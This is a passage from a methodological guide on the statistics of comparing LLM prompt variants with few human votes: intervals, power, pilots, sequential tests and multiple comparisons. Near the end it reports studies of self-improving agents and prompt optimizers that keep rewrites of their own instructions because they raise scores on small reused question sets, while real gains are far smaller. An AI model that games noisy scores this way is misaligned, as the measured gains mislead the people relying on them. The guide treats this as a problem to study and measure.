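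When two versions were compared on 15 pass/fail items, the basic bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 63% of the time on the invented data and 83% of the time on the real data. With 100 items, the figures were 89% and 95.5%. The warning against the basic bootstrap is therefore very well supported for samples of 15 or 30. For samples closer to 100, the evidence comes mostly from the awkward invented cases, but a developer gains little by risking this method when better ones are available.

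### Bonett–Price or the Bayesian paired interval

Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the textbook formula, the bootstrap and the Wilson interval, but disagrees with them about the difference between two versions graded pass or fail on the same questions.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval. Their program draws 10,000 combinations of two true pass rates and a correlation between them, weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed grades, and computes the interval from the weighted differences in pass rate. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which takes one line of arithmetic. The developer adds one imaginary question that only A passes and one that only B passes, and applies the textbook formula for paired data. In the example with 40 questions, this gives ten questions that only B passes and four that only A passes, out of 42, and the interval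 for B's advantage runs from −3 to 31 percentage points.

In Arawjo's simulations on invented data, both intervals contained the true difference more than 95% of the time on average. In the worst scenario, the figure was 91.7% for Bonett–Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian interval. When there was no real difference, Bonett–Price gave a false alarm 1.2% of the time and the Bayesian interval 2.3%, both well under the permitted 5%. When there was a real difference, the Bayesian interval detected it 24.4% of the time and Bonett–Price 20.4%.

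The choice between them depends on which mistake the developer minds more. Arawjo built evalstats to err on the cautious side, and a researcher publishing a result might want the same. A developer who can easily undo a change may prefer the extra power, and a false-alarm rate of 2.3% is still low. Arawjo says the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This is probably because few of the 10,000 random combinations fit a large dataset well. If so, more draws would help. Bowyer and colleagues found that their method beat the non-Bayesian ones they tried, but they didn't try Bonett–Price.

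### Fewer than 15 judgments

The developer with 12 votes would get no statistics from evalstats, which reports none for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says the work needed a cutoff to stay focused, and that this one was loosely informed by simulations in which false alarms were hardest to control without losing power at 15 items. The cutoff also reflects the problems very small samples cause when developers combine human labels with an LLM judge's scores, a technique covered in "Getting more information from the same few raters".

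The floor is a sensible default for a package that has to handle many kinds of data automatically, but a developer can still compute valid results from 12 votes. The exact sign test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the cutoff for any number of independent votes. Arawjo's own results support the Wilson interval from ten items upward, and Bowyer and colleagues tested it with as few as three. The beta calculation works for any count if the developer states the prior.

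With only five decisive votes, no result can give a p-value of 0.05 or lower, because even a unanimous vote gives 0.0625. Six votes must be unanimous to reach that threshold. With larger counts, B needs eight of nine votes, nine of ten, or 12 of 15.

The methods can also give conflicting results with so few votes. For five votes out of five, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%, which excludes 50%, but the sign test doesn't reach significance. The Wilson interval is an approximation, so the developer should rely on the sign test here. The probability that most people prefer B is 98% with the flat prior and 77% with the skeptical one. Because these differ so much, a developer who reports either one should also give the prior and the raw count.

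## Working out how many judgments a comparison needs

Before collecting votes, the developer should decide how small an improvement would still be worth shipping. Suppose prompt B gives longer answers than the current prompt, A, and those answers cost more and take a few extra seconds. If 51% of users preferred B, the developer would probably keep A. If 60% did, switching might be worthwhile. The smallest preference that would justify the switch determines how many votes the comparison needs.

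Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, calls this the smallest effect size of interest and considers it the strongest basis for choosing a sample size. People can disagree about what it should be, but they can settle that by discussion, whereas nobody knows the true preference in advance. If the true preference is at least as strong as the chosen one, the test will miss it no more often than planned, but if it is weaker, the test may miss it more often.

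### From a margin to a number of votes

With *n* independent votes and a true share near 50%, the standard error of the observed share is about 0.5/√*n*. A result is significant at the 5% level if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true share were exactly at that threshold, the observed share would fall short of it half the time, so power would be only 50%. For 90% power, the true share has to be another 1.28 standard errors further out. The preference margin must therefore be 3.24 standard errors:

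margin = 3.24 × 0.5/√*n*, which gives *n* ≈ 2.63/margin²

For 80% power, 1.96 replaces 2.63. The last column of the table uses the exact sign test, under which B needs at least 10 of 12 votes.

| True share preferring B | Margin | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power | Chance that B wins significantly with 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,050 | 4% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 | 8% |
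| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 | 15% |
| 70% | 0.20 | 49 | 66 | 25% |

Halving the margin to be detected quadruples the number of votes needed. A developer with a fixed number of votes can use the formula in reverse to find the margin they can detect. With 100 votes, they have 90% power to detect a margin of about 0.16, which corresponds to 66% of people preferring B. With 12 votes, they have 90% power only if slightly more than 90% of people prefer B.

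These are decisive judgments, so the developer has to allow for ties. Lee found that in close comparisons on Arena, ties typically made up about 21% of votes. At that rate, 263 decisive judgments would take about 333 comparisons.

If a test is large enough, it is also informative when it finds no difference. If 263 votes split almost evenly, the 95% interval for B's share runs from about 44% to 56%, so the developer can rule out a 60% preference. If 12 votes split six to six, the interval runs from 25% to 75%.

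### How often real comparisons are close

To see what margins occur in practice, Lee examined votes from Arena and human judgments from MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions for testing chatbots. The Arena data included 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments each. The median margin was 0.32, which takes only about 26 votes to detect. But six of the 34 pairs had margins of at most 0.10, and the median among those six was 0.072, which takes about 506 votes.

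Six out of 34 is a small count, with a Wilson interval from 8% to 34%. The pairs also weren't a random sample, since comparisons with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. Close comparisons may therefore be more common than 17.6% among models generally. They are probably even more common among variants of one prompt, which usually run on the same model.

Lee also reports margins of at most 0.10 in 14% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of comparisons between coding models. Those figures are harder to interpret because they include comparisons with as few as ten votes. Even if 70% of people preferred one model, ten votes would split six to four or closer about a third of the time.

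Lee has weaker support for the claim that MT-Bench's fixed set of structured questions produces larger margins and makes differences easier to detect. The median margin on MT-Bench was 0.285, slightly smaller than on Arena, and three of its 15 model pairs (20%) had margins of at most 0.10.

The argument depends on two other results. First, in random draws of 50 votes per pair, the typical result was 6.6 standard errors from an even split on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. However, this calculation seems to include many more Arena pairs than the original 34, so the choice of models may explain some of the gap. Second, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between questions on Arena as on MT-Bench. But almost every Arena question had only one vote for a given pair of models, so the calculation couldn't separate differences between questions from differences between voters. Well-chosen questions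 may well help, as "Getting more information from the same few raters" discusses, but these data don't show by how much.

Lee also tested a way to save votes by using some of them to find the types of question that divide the two models most, then using the rest on those types. When preferences are spread across many types, this can't do much better than sampling the types in proportion to how common they are. In replays of real votes, the method brought no average gain on Arena and raised average power on MT-Bench from 6.7% to 8.1%.

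### Planning from a pilot

A developer might estimate the margin with a *pilot*, a small preliminary test, instead of choosing it. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. The developer puts the observed margin into the formula and checks whether collecting the resulting number of judgments is feasible. If it isn't, the developer should use a more controlled set of questions or report that the comparison has too little power. In the paper's worked example, 56% of 50 votes favor one model, so the margin is 0.06 and, by the formula, the comparison needs 731 votes.

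However, 28 votes out of 50 give a Wilson interval from 0.42 to 0.69. At the upper end, the formula gives a requirement of only about 74 votes. The interval also includes 0.50, for which no number of votes is enough. If one voter had switched to the model, the required number would have been 411, and if one had switched away from it, 1,644.

Suppose the true share is 56%. About one pilot in six would show at least 64%, which would lead the developer to budget for 134 votes or fewer. A test with 134 votes has only about 28% power to detect a 56% preference, although the developer believes it has 90%.

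Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, prove that this is a general problem. For experiments that compare the averages of two groups, they show that a sample size computed from a pilot has no finite expected value, because the observed effect can be arbitrarily close to zero and the formula divides by its square. For example, if a pilot vote splits 25 to 25, the observed effect is zero and the formula gives no finite sample size. The paper's simulations exaggerate the problem, because the pilot effects it reports vary about four times as much as its own formula implies. But the proof doesn't depend on the simulations.

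Running the larger test only when the pilot looks promising makes the problem worse. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, also warn about how researchers follow up pilots. Suppose a developer continues only if B gets 29 to 32 of 50 pilot votes, which is encouraging but not significant. The formula will then always give a sample size between 134 and 411 votes, a range the developer could have calculated before running the pilot. Stopping at 28 votes or fewer would also reject about a third of the prompts that 60% of people prefer.

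Lee has some evidence that early margins are informative. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 votes, the margin after 50 votes had a correlation of 0.93 with the final margin. But that correlation covers pairs with very different margins. Fifty votes can easily be enough to distinguish a 90% preference from a 55% one and still be too few to distinguish 55% from 60%.

A pilot can therefore detect a very lopsided preference, but a result that clear may leave little need for a larger test. Liu and Yamamoto, like Lakens, recommend planning from an effect size chosen on practical grounds. The pilot is still useful for checking the instructions and estimating how many raters will call a tie.

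### Why 50 examples can be enough

Some research seems to show that much smaller tests work. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024), Shaib, Barrow and colleagues hired freelancers to rank news summaries written by GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM. They collected rankings for 100 articles from each of three collections, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from each 100. Sets of 50 articles always favored the same model as the full set, and the researchers concluded that 50 were enough.

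Effect size explains most of the apparent conflict with Lee. On one collection, raters preferred GPT-4 to each of the other models 79% of the time, a margin of 0.29. By the formula, detecting it takes only 31 votes. StableLM beat FlanT5 by 54% to 46%, a margin of 0.04, which would take about 1,640 votes. If we treat the 100 results as independent votes, the interval for StableLM's share runs from 44% to 63%, so the study can't show which of those two models people prefer.

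Drawing smaller sets from the same 100 articles shows only how well 50 articles reproduce the result from all 100 with the same few raters. The better model may not have won on the full 100. When Shaib and colleagues asked raters to imagine they were monitoring the news for important events, FlanT5 came out ahead with 53%. That purpose may have changed the raters' preferences, but two nearly equal models could also have swapped places by chance.

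The two variants a developer is comparing may not differ as much as GPT-4 and StableLM did, and two wordings of one system prompt usually won't.

### When a small test gives a significant result

Low power also makes significant results misleading. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) describe significant results that point in the wrong direction (*Type S* errors, for sign) or overstate the size of the effect (*Type M* errors, for magnitude).

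Suppose 60% of people prefer B to A and the developer collects 12 votes. B gets at least ten of them, enough for a significant result, about 8% of the time. Its observed share is then at least 83%, or 33 points above an even split. That is at least 3.3 times the true margin of 10 points. With this few votes, only an exaggerated result can be significant. Significant results would still usually favor B, with A winning about one in 30.

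If only 55% prefer B, about one in six significant results favors A, and the observed margin in a significant result is at least 6.7 times the true one. The developer could see a large lead with a p-value below 0.05 and still choose the wrong prompt.

Gelman and Carlin show that larger samples can have the same problem when the true effect is tiny. One study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research suggests that real differences of this kind are well under one percentage point. Even if the true difference were one point, a study of that size would have only about 6% power. Of the significant results from such studies, 19% would have the wrong sign, and on average they would overstate the size of the difference eightfold.

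Both problems shrink as power rises. Exaggeration becomes a concern when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs when it is below about 10%. At 80% power, significant results overstate the effect by only 12% on average. So it is a mistake to be especially impressed when a prompt reaches significance with only 12 volunteers. With the skeptical prior from "Reading a small count of preferences", ten votes out of 12 give an estimated true share of 58%. For most prompt rewrites, that is a more plausible forecast than the observed 83%.

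Gelman and Carlin also object to planning from the smallest important effect, because the true effect may be much smaller. For example, a developer might care only about preferences of 60% or more, while most rewrites shift preferences by a point or two. That is a good reason not to treat the chosen margin as a prediction, but it doesn't justify collecting a thousand votes to detect a preference too small to make switching worthwhile. The developer can set the number of votes from the smallest worthwhile margin, then use realistic margins from past comparisons to judge how far to trust the result.

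### Votes are not people

The formula counts independent votes, and several votes by one person aren't independent. Suppose ten volunteers judge 12 questions each. To work out how many independent votes their 120 votes are worth, the developer needs to know how consistent each person's choices are.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how similar one rater's votes are to each other. It is 0 if knowing one of a rater's votes doesn't help predict the others, and 1 if each rater always makes the same choice. If two prompts are equally popular overall and the ICC is 0.2, two votes by the same rater agree 60% of the time instead of 50%.

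If each rater casts *m* votes, the average of those votes has more variance than the average of *m* independent votes. Besides the variance of each vote, the calculation has to include the covariance between every pair of votes by the same rater. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains a short derivation, and the result is that the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

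design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent votes that would be as informative. With 12 votes per person and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2, so the 120 votes are as informative as about 38 independent votes. The table shows how the effective sample size changes when different numbers of people supply the 120 votes.

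| Raters | Votes from each | Effective sample size with an ICC of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 120 |
| 40 | 3 | 86 |
| 20 | 6 | 60 |
| 10 | 12 | 38 |
| 3 | 40 | 14 |

Extra votes from the same raters soon add little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that for repeated ratings by AI models, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ICC, however many ratings there are. By the same formula, with an ICC of 0.2, each person's votes count as at most five independent votes, so ten people's count as at most 50. Reaching 263 would take at least 53 people. A panel of AI judges can have the same weakness, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates.

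The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, and ten raters are too few to estimate the ICC well. A simple and safe alternative is to reduce each rater's judgments to one verdict, such as the prompt that person chose more often, and apply the sign test to the verdicts. This loses some information but avoids counting ten people as 120.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) concludes from simulations that many human evaluations of language systems have too little statistical power, and recommends more raters per item in particular. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) finds, also in simulations, that power drops sharply when only a few people supply a fixed number of judgments.

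More recently, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using real ratings. The researchers repeatedly resampled existing datasets and compared a simulated model that matched the human ratings with one they had made slightly worse. One dataset contained social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the researchers ignored that the same people had rated a whole batch, 500 ratings were enough to detect the worse model on most of their eight measures. When they took the batches into account, four of those measures needed 2,500 ratings. They tested only a few budget sizes, so the fivefold increase is approximate.

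Lee checked whether dependence between votes affected the Arena results and found almost no effect. But the check grouped votes by question, and nearly every question had only one vote for a given pair of models. It couldn't detect dependence between votes by the same visitor, and Arena lets visitors vote as often as they like, so the formula's numbers are minimums. The formula also assumes that raters are a random sample of the target population. "Accounting for who chose to respond" covers samples that aren't random.

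### New raters and new questions

A developer usually wants a result that would hold for other users asking other questions. That takes both enough raters and enough questions, because having more of one can't make up for having too few of the other.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight language models used emojis to summarize the emotion of sentences, and three Bangla speakers rated every model's emojis for the same 290 sentences, making 6,960 ratings in all. The usual test, which treats sentences as the sample, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test that treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters found none.

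The raters' disagreements about which models were better were larger than the average differences between the models. Leaving out one rater put Claude 3 Haiku first, and leaving out another put it last. One rater strongly favored longer strings of emojis, while another showed no such preference.

With only three raters, the stricter test has very little power, so the models may differ in quality even though it found no difference. Still, the 6,960 ratings weren't enough to establish which model other Bangla speakers would prefer. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters for the same 290 sentences, and that three raters could never produce one, however many sentences they rated. Even 27 may be too few, because disagreement among the raters could explain all the observed differences between models. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which describes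 a much larger test of speech systems for Indian languages, reports that rankings became stable with about 100 to 200 raters.

Too few questions cause the opposite problem. If a thousand people compare A and B on the same three questions, the developer learns precisely which prompt people prefer on those three, but little about other questions. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) discusses this problem in psychology experiments, where researchers often show everyone the same words or pictures. If the analysis ignores that other words or pictures could have given different results, adding participants raises the false alarm rate, which can approach 100%.

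A developer can get more information from the same number of votes by giving raters different questions. Suppose 100 raters cast five votes each, and differences between raters and differences between questions each account for 10% of the variance in votes. If everyone judges the same five questions, the 500 votes are equivalent to about 44 independent votes. If each rater gets five questions that no one else gets, they are equivalent to about 357. Each rater still sees both prompts' answers to the same question, so the comparison stays paired.

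Giving every volunteer the same questions makes sense when those questions are all the developer cares about, such as a fixed list of tasks that the assistant must handle. Otherwise, the 12 volunteers should each bring their own question, and the developer should look for more volunteers before asking the first 12 for more votes.

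## Comparing several variants and checking results repeatedly

The calculations so far apply when a developer compares one new prompt with the old one and looks at the result once. In practice, if the first rewrite disappoints, the developer writes another, shows it to the same volunteers, and watches the score as votes come in. Each extra attempt and each extra look makes it more likely that a new prompt will appear better by chance.

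### The best of five equal prompts

Suppose the developer writes five new prompts, none better or worse than prompt A, and 12 people compare each one with A. Every vote is then a coin toss, and each new prompt has a 7.3% chance of getting nine or more votes. The chance that none of the five gets that many is 0.927^5, or 68%, so there is a 32% chance that at least one does as well as prompt B did.

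The developer will look most closely at the top-scoring prompt. If five prompts are all worthless, so that each has an expected share of 50%, the best of them should score about 67% on average with 12 votes each. Each share has a standard error of 14.4 percentage points, and the largest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, which adds about 17 points. An exact calculation gives 7.99 votes out of 12, also 67%.

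| Equal prompts tried | Chance that one gets 9 or more of 12 | Chance that one gets 10 or more | Average score of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 32% | 9% | 67% |
| 10 | 53% | 18% | 72% |
| 20 | 78% | 32% | 76% |

If 12 new people compare the winner with A, its expected score is 50%. Its first score was higher because the developer picked the prompt whose votes happened to come out best, and that luck can't be expected to repeat with new votes. Statisticians call the drop *regression to the mean* and the overstatement in the first score the *winner's curse*.

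The winner's curse is smaller when the prompts really differ, but it doesn't disappear. Under the skeptical prior from "Reading a small count of preferences", the top-scoring prompt of five would score about 69%, but about 54% of people would actually prefer it. More than three-quarters of its apparent lead over 50% would therefore be luck.

The table assumes separate votes for each prompt. If the same 12 people compare all five prompts with the same answers from A, an unusually bad set of answers from A will make all five look good. Sharing voters and answers makes a false winner somewhat less likely, but false winners tend to appear together, so several prompts beating A at once is weaker evidence than it seems.

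Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model produced four rewrites, scored them on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop used 16 questions to choose, its final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements, which is some support for starting out skeptical of new rewrites.

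### Checking after every few votes

A single prompt can also appear to win by chance if the developer checks the results repeatedly. If the prompts are equally good, a developer who runs a sign test once, after 12 votes, has a 3.9% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or lower. Checking after every vote and stopping at the first such p-value raises that chance to 7.1% by the twelfth vote.

The chance of a false alarm keeps growing with repeated checks. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulates this procedure to reproduce a table that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published in 1969. The chance reaches about 10% by 20 votes, 17% by 50 and 23% by 100. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that it approaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of votes.

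Checking results less often lowers the error rate, but not enough. According to Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated in 1974 that checking results ten times at even intervals raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20%.

*Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) applies several stopping rules to 345 real online experiments. Unadjusted peeking led to 78 launch recommendations, but 50 of those experiments would have shown no significant difference if they had run to completion. Some of the 50 may still have been improvements too small for the full experiment to detect, so not all of those recommendations were necessarily errors.

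A developer who knows in advance how many times they will look at the results can use a stricter threshold each time. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a course text, gives the *Pocock rule* thresholds as 0.0294 for two looks, 0.0158 for five and 0.0106 for ten. These keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. With five looks, one after every 12 votes, B would need at least 11 of the first 12 votes to win at the first look. The *O'Brien–Fleming rule* makes an early win almost impossible but allows a threshold of 0.0417 at the fifth and last look. It suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid overreacting to the first few votes.

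Even with a valid threshold, stopping early exaggerates the effect, because the tests that stop early are the ones whose early results were high by chance. In the course text's simulation of ten looks under the Pocock rule, the true effect was 0.35, but the significant results had an average estimated effect of 0.53.

### The sequential probability ratio test

A developer who wants to check the results after each vote can use Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT). It compares two specific claims and stops when the votes favor one of them strongly enough.

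The developer first chooses two claims to compare. In this example, the first is that 50% of people prefer B, and the second is that 65% do, which is the smallest preference worth acting on. A vote for B is 0.65/0.50 = 1.3 times as likely under the second claim as under the first, and a vote for A is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7 times as likely. Multiplying the ratios for all the votes shows how strongly the votes support the second claim over the first. Adding the ratios' natural logarithms is easier, so each vote for B adds 0.262 to a running score and each vote for A subtracts 0.357.

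Next, the developer chooses the error rates. To keep both kinds of mistake at about 5%, the developer collects votes one at a time until the score reaches either 2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05), or −2.94. The developer accepts B at the upper bound and keeps A at the lower bound.

Nine votes for B and three for A give 9 × 0.262 − 3 × 0.357 = 1.29, so testing continues. B would need seven more votes in a row to win. Starting from zero, B could win with 12 straight votes, or A with nine.

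If the true share is 50% or 65%, the test needs about 60 votes on average, compared with about 115 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. If the true share is near 58%, about halfway between the two claims, the average is roughly 100 votes, and some tests need far more. The test is then about equally likely to accept either claim, so the developer shouldn't treat a result in favor of B as proof that 65% of people prefer it. To detect a 55% preference, the developer has to set the second claim to 55%, and the test will need many more votes.

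### Bets and confidence sequences

*E-values* measure evidence in a way that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses them to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own prompt. An e-value can be understood as the money held by a gambler who starts with $1. Before each decisive comparison, the gambler bets half the money that the new version will win. A win multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore accept the new version as soon as the money reaches $20 and keep the risk of a false alarm within that limit.

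Nine wins and three losses give 1.5^9 × 0.5^3, or $4.81. Four more straight wins would bring the total above $20.

This betting method is closely related to the SPRT. Betting 30% each time would multiply the money by 1.3 or 0.7, the same ratios as before. Betting half corresponds to setting the SPRT's second claim at 75%. The bet size therefore determines which improvements the test can find. With half-sized bets, the money tends to shrink over time unless more than about 63% of people prefer the new version, so the developer would usually miss a 60% preference however many votes came in.

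The matching interval is called a *confidence sequence*. It contains every value of the true share that the bets haven't yet ruled out, and it has a 95% chance of containing the true share at every look, not just at one chosen in advance. For nine votes out of 12, a common version, with bets spread evenly over all possible shares, runs from 0.34 to 0.97, compared with 0.47 to 0.91 for the Wilson interval.

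*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) reports simulations in which people chose at random between pairs of imaginary political candidates. Checking an ordinary p-value every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, gave a false alarm about 35% of the time, while the matching method for repeated checks stayed below 5%. That method's wider intervals, called confidence sequences, can miss effects that ordinary intervals detect. In a real survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while confidence sequences did so for 20.

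### How Stockfish tests its changes

Like prompt developers, the developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, have to evaluate many small changes whose effects are usually hard to tell from noise. Their testing system, Fishtest, has volunteers' computers play the new version against the old one. It applies a form of the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) to the results, as Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes.

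A change must first pass a test with fast games and then another with slow ones. Each test compares two possible gains in Elo, the scale of chess strength. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the test with fast games compares a gain of 0 with a gain of 2, and the test with slow games compares 0.5 with 2.5.

NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20250816-0951* (2025) records a change to Stockfish that passed both the fast and slow tests. In 32,448 fast games, the new version won 8,651, lost 8,342 and drew the rest. In 73,854 slow games, it won 19,042 and lost 18,649. Each test stopped when the log-likelihood ratio reached 2.95, just past the bound of 2.94. The new version won only about 50.5% of the slow games that weren't drawn, but Stockfish's developers can build on many such small gains because they test each one so thoroughly.

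The second test uses new games, so lucky results in the first don't carry over. A change that made no difference would have about a 5% chance of passing the fast test and, if it passed, at most about a 5% chance of passing the slow one. At most about one such change in 400 would pass both.

Fishtest also analyzes games in pairs, with five possible results per pair, instead of treating every game as independent. This is the same precaution as grouping one rater's votes. When contributors want to remove code, they test a different pair of claims, a loss of 1.75 Elo against a gain of 0.25, so they don't have to prove that the simpler version is stronger. A prompt developer could run a similar test before deleting an instruction that no longer seems to help.

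Stockfish's numbers don't suit a pool of volunteers, though. In the forum discussion *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott points out that Fishtest's settings are meant for small improvements and that larger expected gains call for different settings. Another participant had used Fishtest's settings to compare two obviously unequal versions of a program, and the test didn't stop until one had won 149 games and lost 30. Stockfish's developers can also generate as many new games as their computers can run, each with a definite result, while a developer who has to ask people for their opinions runs out of people much sooner.

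### Correcting for many comparisons

If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% in five independent tests of equally good prompts and 40.1% in ten, according to clinical trial slides from the University of Washington (2024). The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The *Šidák correction* uses the exact formula for independent tests and is slightly less strict. With five prompts, both lower the threshold for each p-value from 0.05 to about 0.01, so a prompt needs 11 votes out of 12 instead of ten.

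The number of comparisons grows quickly if the developer compares every version with every other. Eight models and five prompts make 40 combinations and 780 pairs. At the usual 0.05 threshold, 780 tests of equal combinations would produce about 39 false findings. After a Bonferroni correction, a pair would need at least 15 votes to show a significant difference, even if every vote favored the same combination.

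For a grid like this, Arawjo recommends Šidák-adjusted intervals for the differences and a *step-down* procedure for the p-values. A step-down procedure starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold after each significant result. Shaffer's version also accounts for which comparisons can be false alarms at the same time. If prompts A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so after that first finding among three prompts, at most one of the two remaining comparisons can be a false alarm, and the next one can be tested at the full 0.05. The Romano–Wolf version estimates from the data how strongly the comparisons are correlated, which avoids over-correcting when the same questions are hard for every prompt. Arawjo recommends this version only for 30 or more items.

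Correcting for multiple comparisons can't make up for a small dataset. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets and used 120 tickets to establish which was best. A developer who picked the top scorer on a random 20 tickets would have chosen a worse prompt 43% of the time. Corrected intervals ruled out the worst prompt only 3% of the time with 20 tickets, but 97% of the time with 80. They never ruled out the best prompt in 1,500 draws of tickets.

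It's often better to make fewer comparisons. If the developer only wants to replace the current combination, 39 comparisons are enough, and the threshold becomes 20 times less strict.

Some statisticians object to correcting for multiple tests. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that each test keeps its own error rate, and that the higher rate applies only to a claim about the whole group, such as "at least one of these prompts beats A". This is a fair point when a developer cared about one particular prompt from the start, because testing four others doesn't weaken the evidence for that one. But a developer who tests five prompts and announces the top scorer has used the votes to choose which claim to make, so the higher rate applies.

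The Bayesian objection is stronger. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) defends checking repeatedly if the developer relies on posterior probabilities and the model's assumptions are right. With the skeptical prior, nine votes out of 12 give an 80% probability that most people prefer the prompt, whether it was the only one tested or the best of 20. The developer doesn't need to correct further for the number of prompts, because the prior already accounts for how rarely a rewrite makes much difference. With the flat prior, the same votes would give 95%, even for a prompt that won by luck. The method therefore protects against false winners only to the extent that the prior matches the prompts the developer actually writes.

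### How prompts come to fit a small pool

Besides the risk of a lucky result, reusing a pool of volunteers can fit the prompt too closely to them. Suppose one volunteer complains that an answer about tax is too long, so the developer shortens the answers. Another wants more code examples, and the developer adds them. After six rounds, the prompt may be better for these 12 people and their questions. Asking them again would confirm the improvement, but other users may see no benefit. Machine learning researchers call this *overfitting*.

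The effect can be large with *prompt optimizers*, programs that write and test prompts automatically. Hu and Tang recently tested one called GEPA, which analyzes a model's mistakes, rewrites the instructions, and returns the version that scores best on a reused set of examples. On a task of sorting bank customers' questions, the measured gain with 16 examples was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. When the researchers restarted GEPA from its own best result, the measured gain was a further 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 examples, the measured gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real ones were 0.8 and 1.9. Late rounds are especially risky because there is less left to gain and just as much noise.

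Some prompt optimizations go better. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the tuning examples, nine also improved on the new ones.

A small set of examples can also hide a difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by more than eight points on 120 other examples. A prompt optimizer may also copy answers from its examples into the prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) addresses this risk by testing on separate topics. A developer can do much the same as the optimizer by adding an instruction for each question the model answered badly for a volunteer.

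Most of these experiments used tasks with known answers, so they don't show how quickly a prompt overfits to a group of volunteers. I expect overfitting to be worse with volunteers, because the developer can fit the prompt to their tastes as well as their questions.

### Stricter rules for keeping a change

One response is to demand stronger evidence at every round. ZayxShawn tested this with small models and a deliberately harmful instruction that the agent could remove. An agent that kept every change that raised the score removed the instruction, but 30% to 42% of the changes it kept brought no improvement on separate questions. With the betting test, the agent made only the one useful change. When no large improvement was available, the agent kept 13 to 21 changes per run under the simple rule, most of them useless, and fewer than one under the betting test.

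The stricter rule's one-in-20 guarantee applies to each change separately, so an agent that tries 100 worthless changes could keep about five. The experiments seem to strongly favor the rule, but they used only three to five runs per setting, and the planted improvement was large and easy to detect.

Hu and Tang's larger study found no overall benefit from stricter rules. One such rule was to choose a rewrite on half of the small question set and confirm it on the other half. The resulting prompts scored 1.6 points lower on average than those from the simple rule, though the difference could be due to chance. Requiring a significant result from McNemar's test lowered scores by 7 to 12 points on one task. The first rewrites on that task were usually real improvements, and a strict test with so few questions probably rejected many of them.

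So a developer can reasonably explore with a loose rule, as long as they don't use the exploratory score to justify shipping. In the same study, scoring the first and the latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

### Choose on one set, confirm on another

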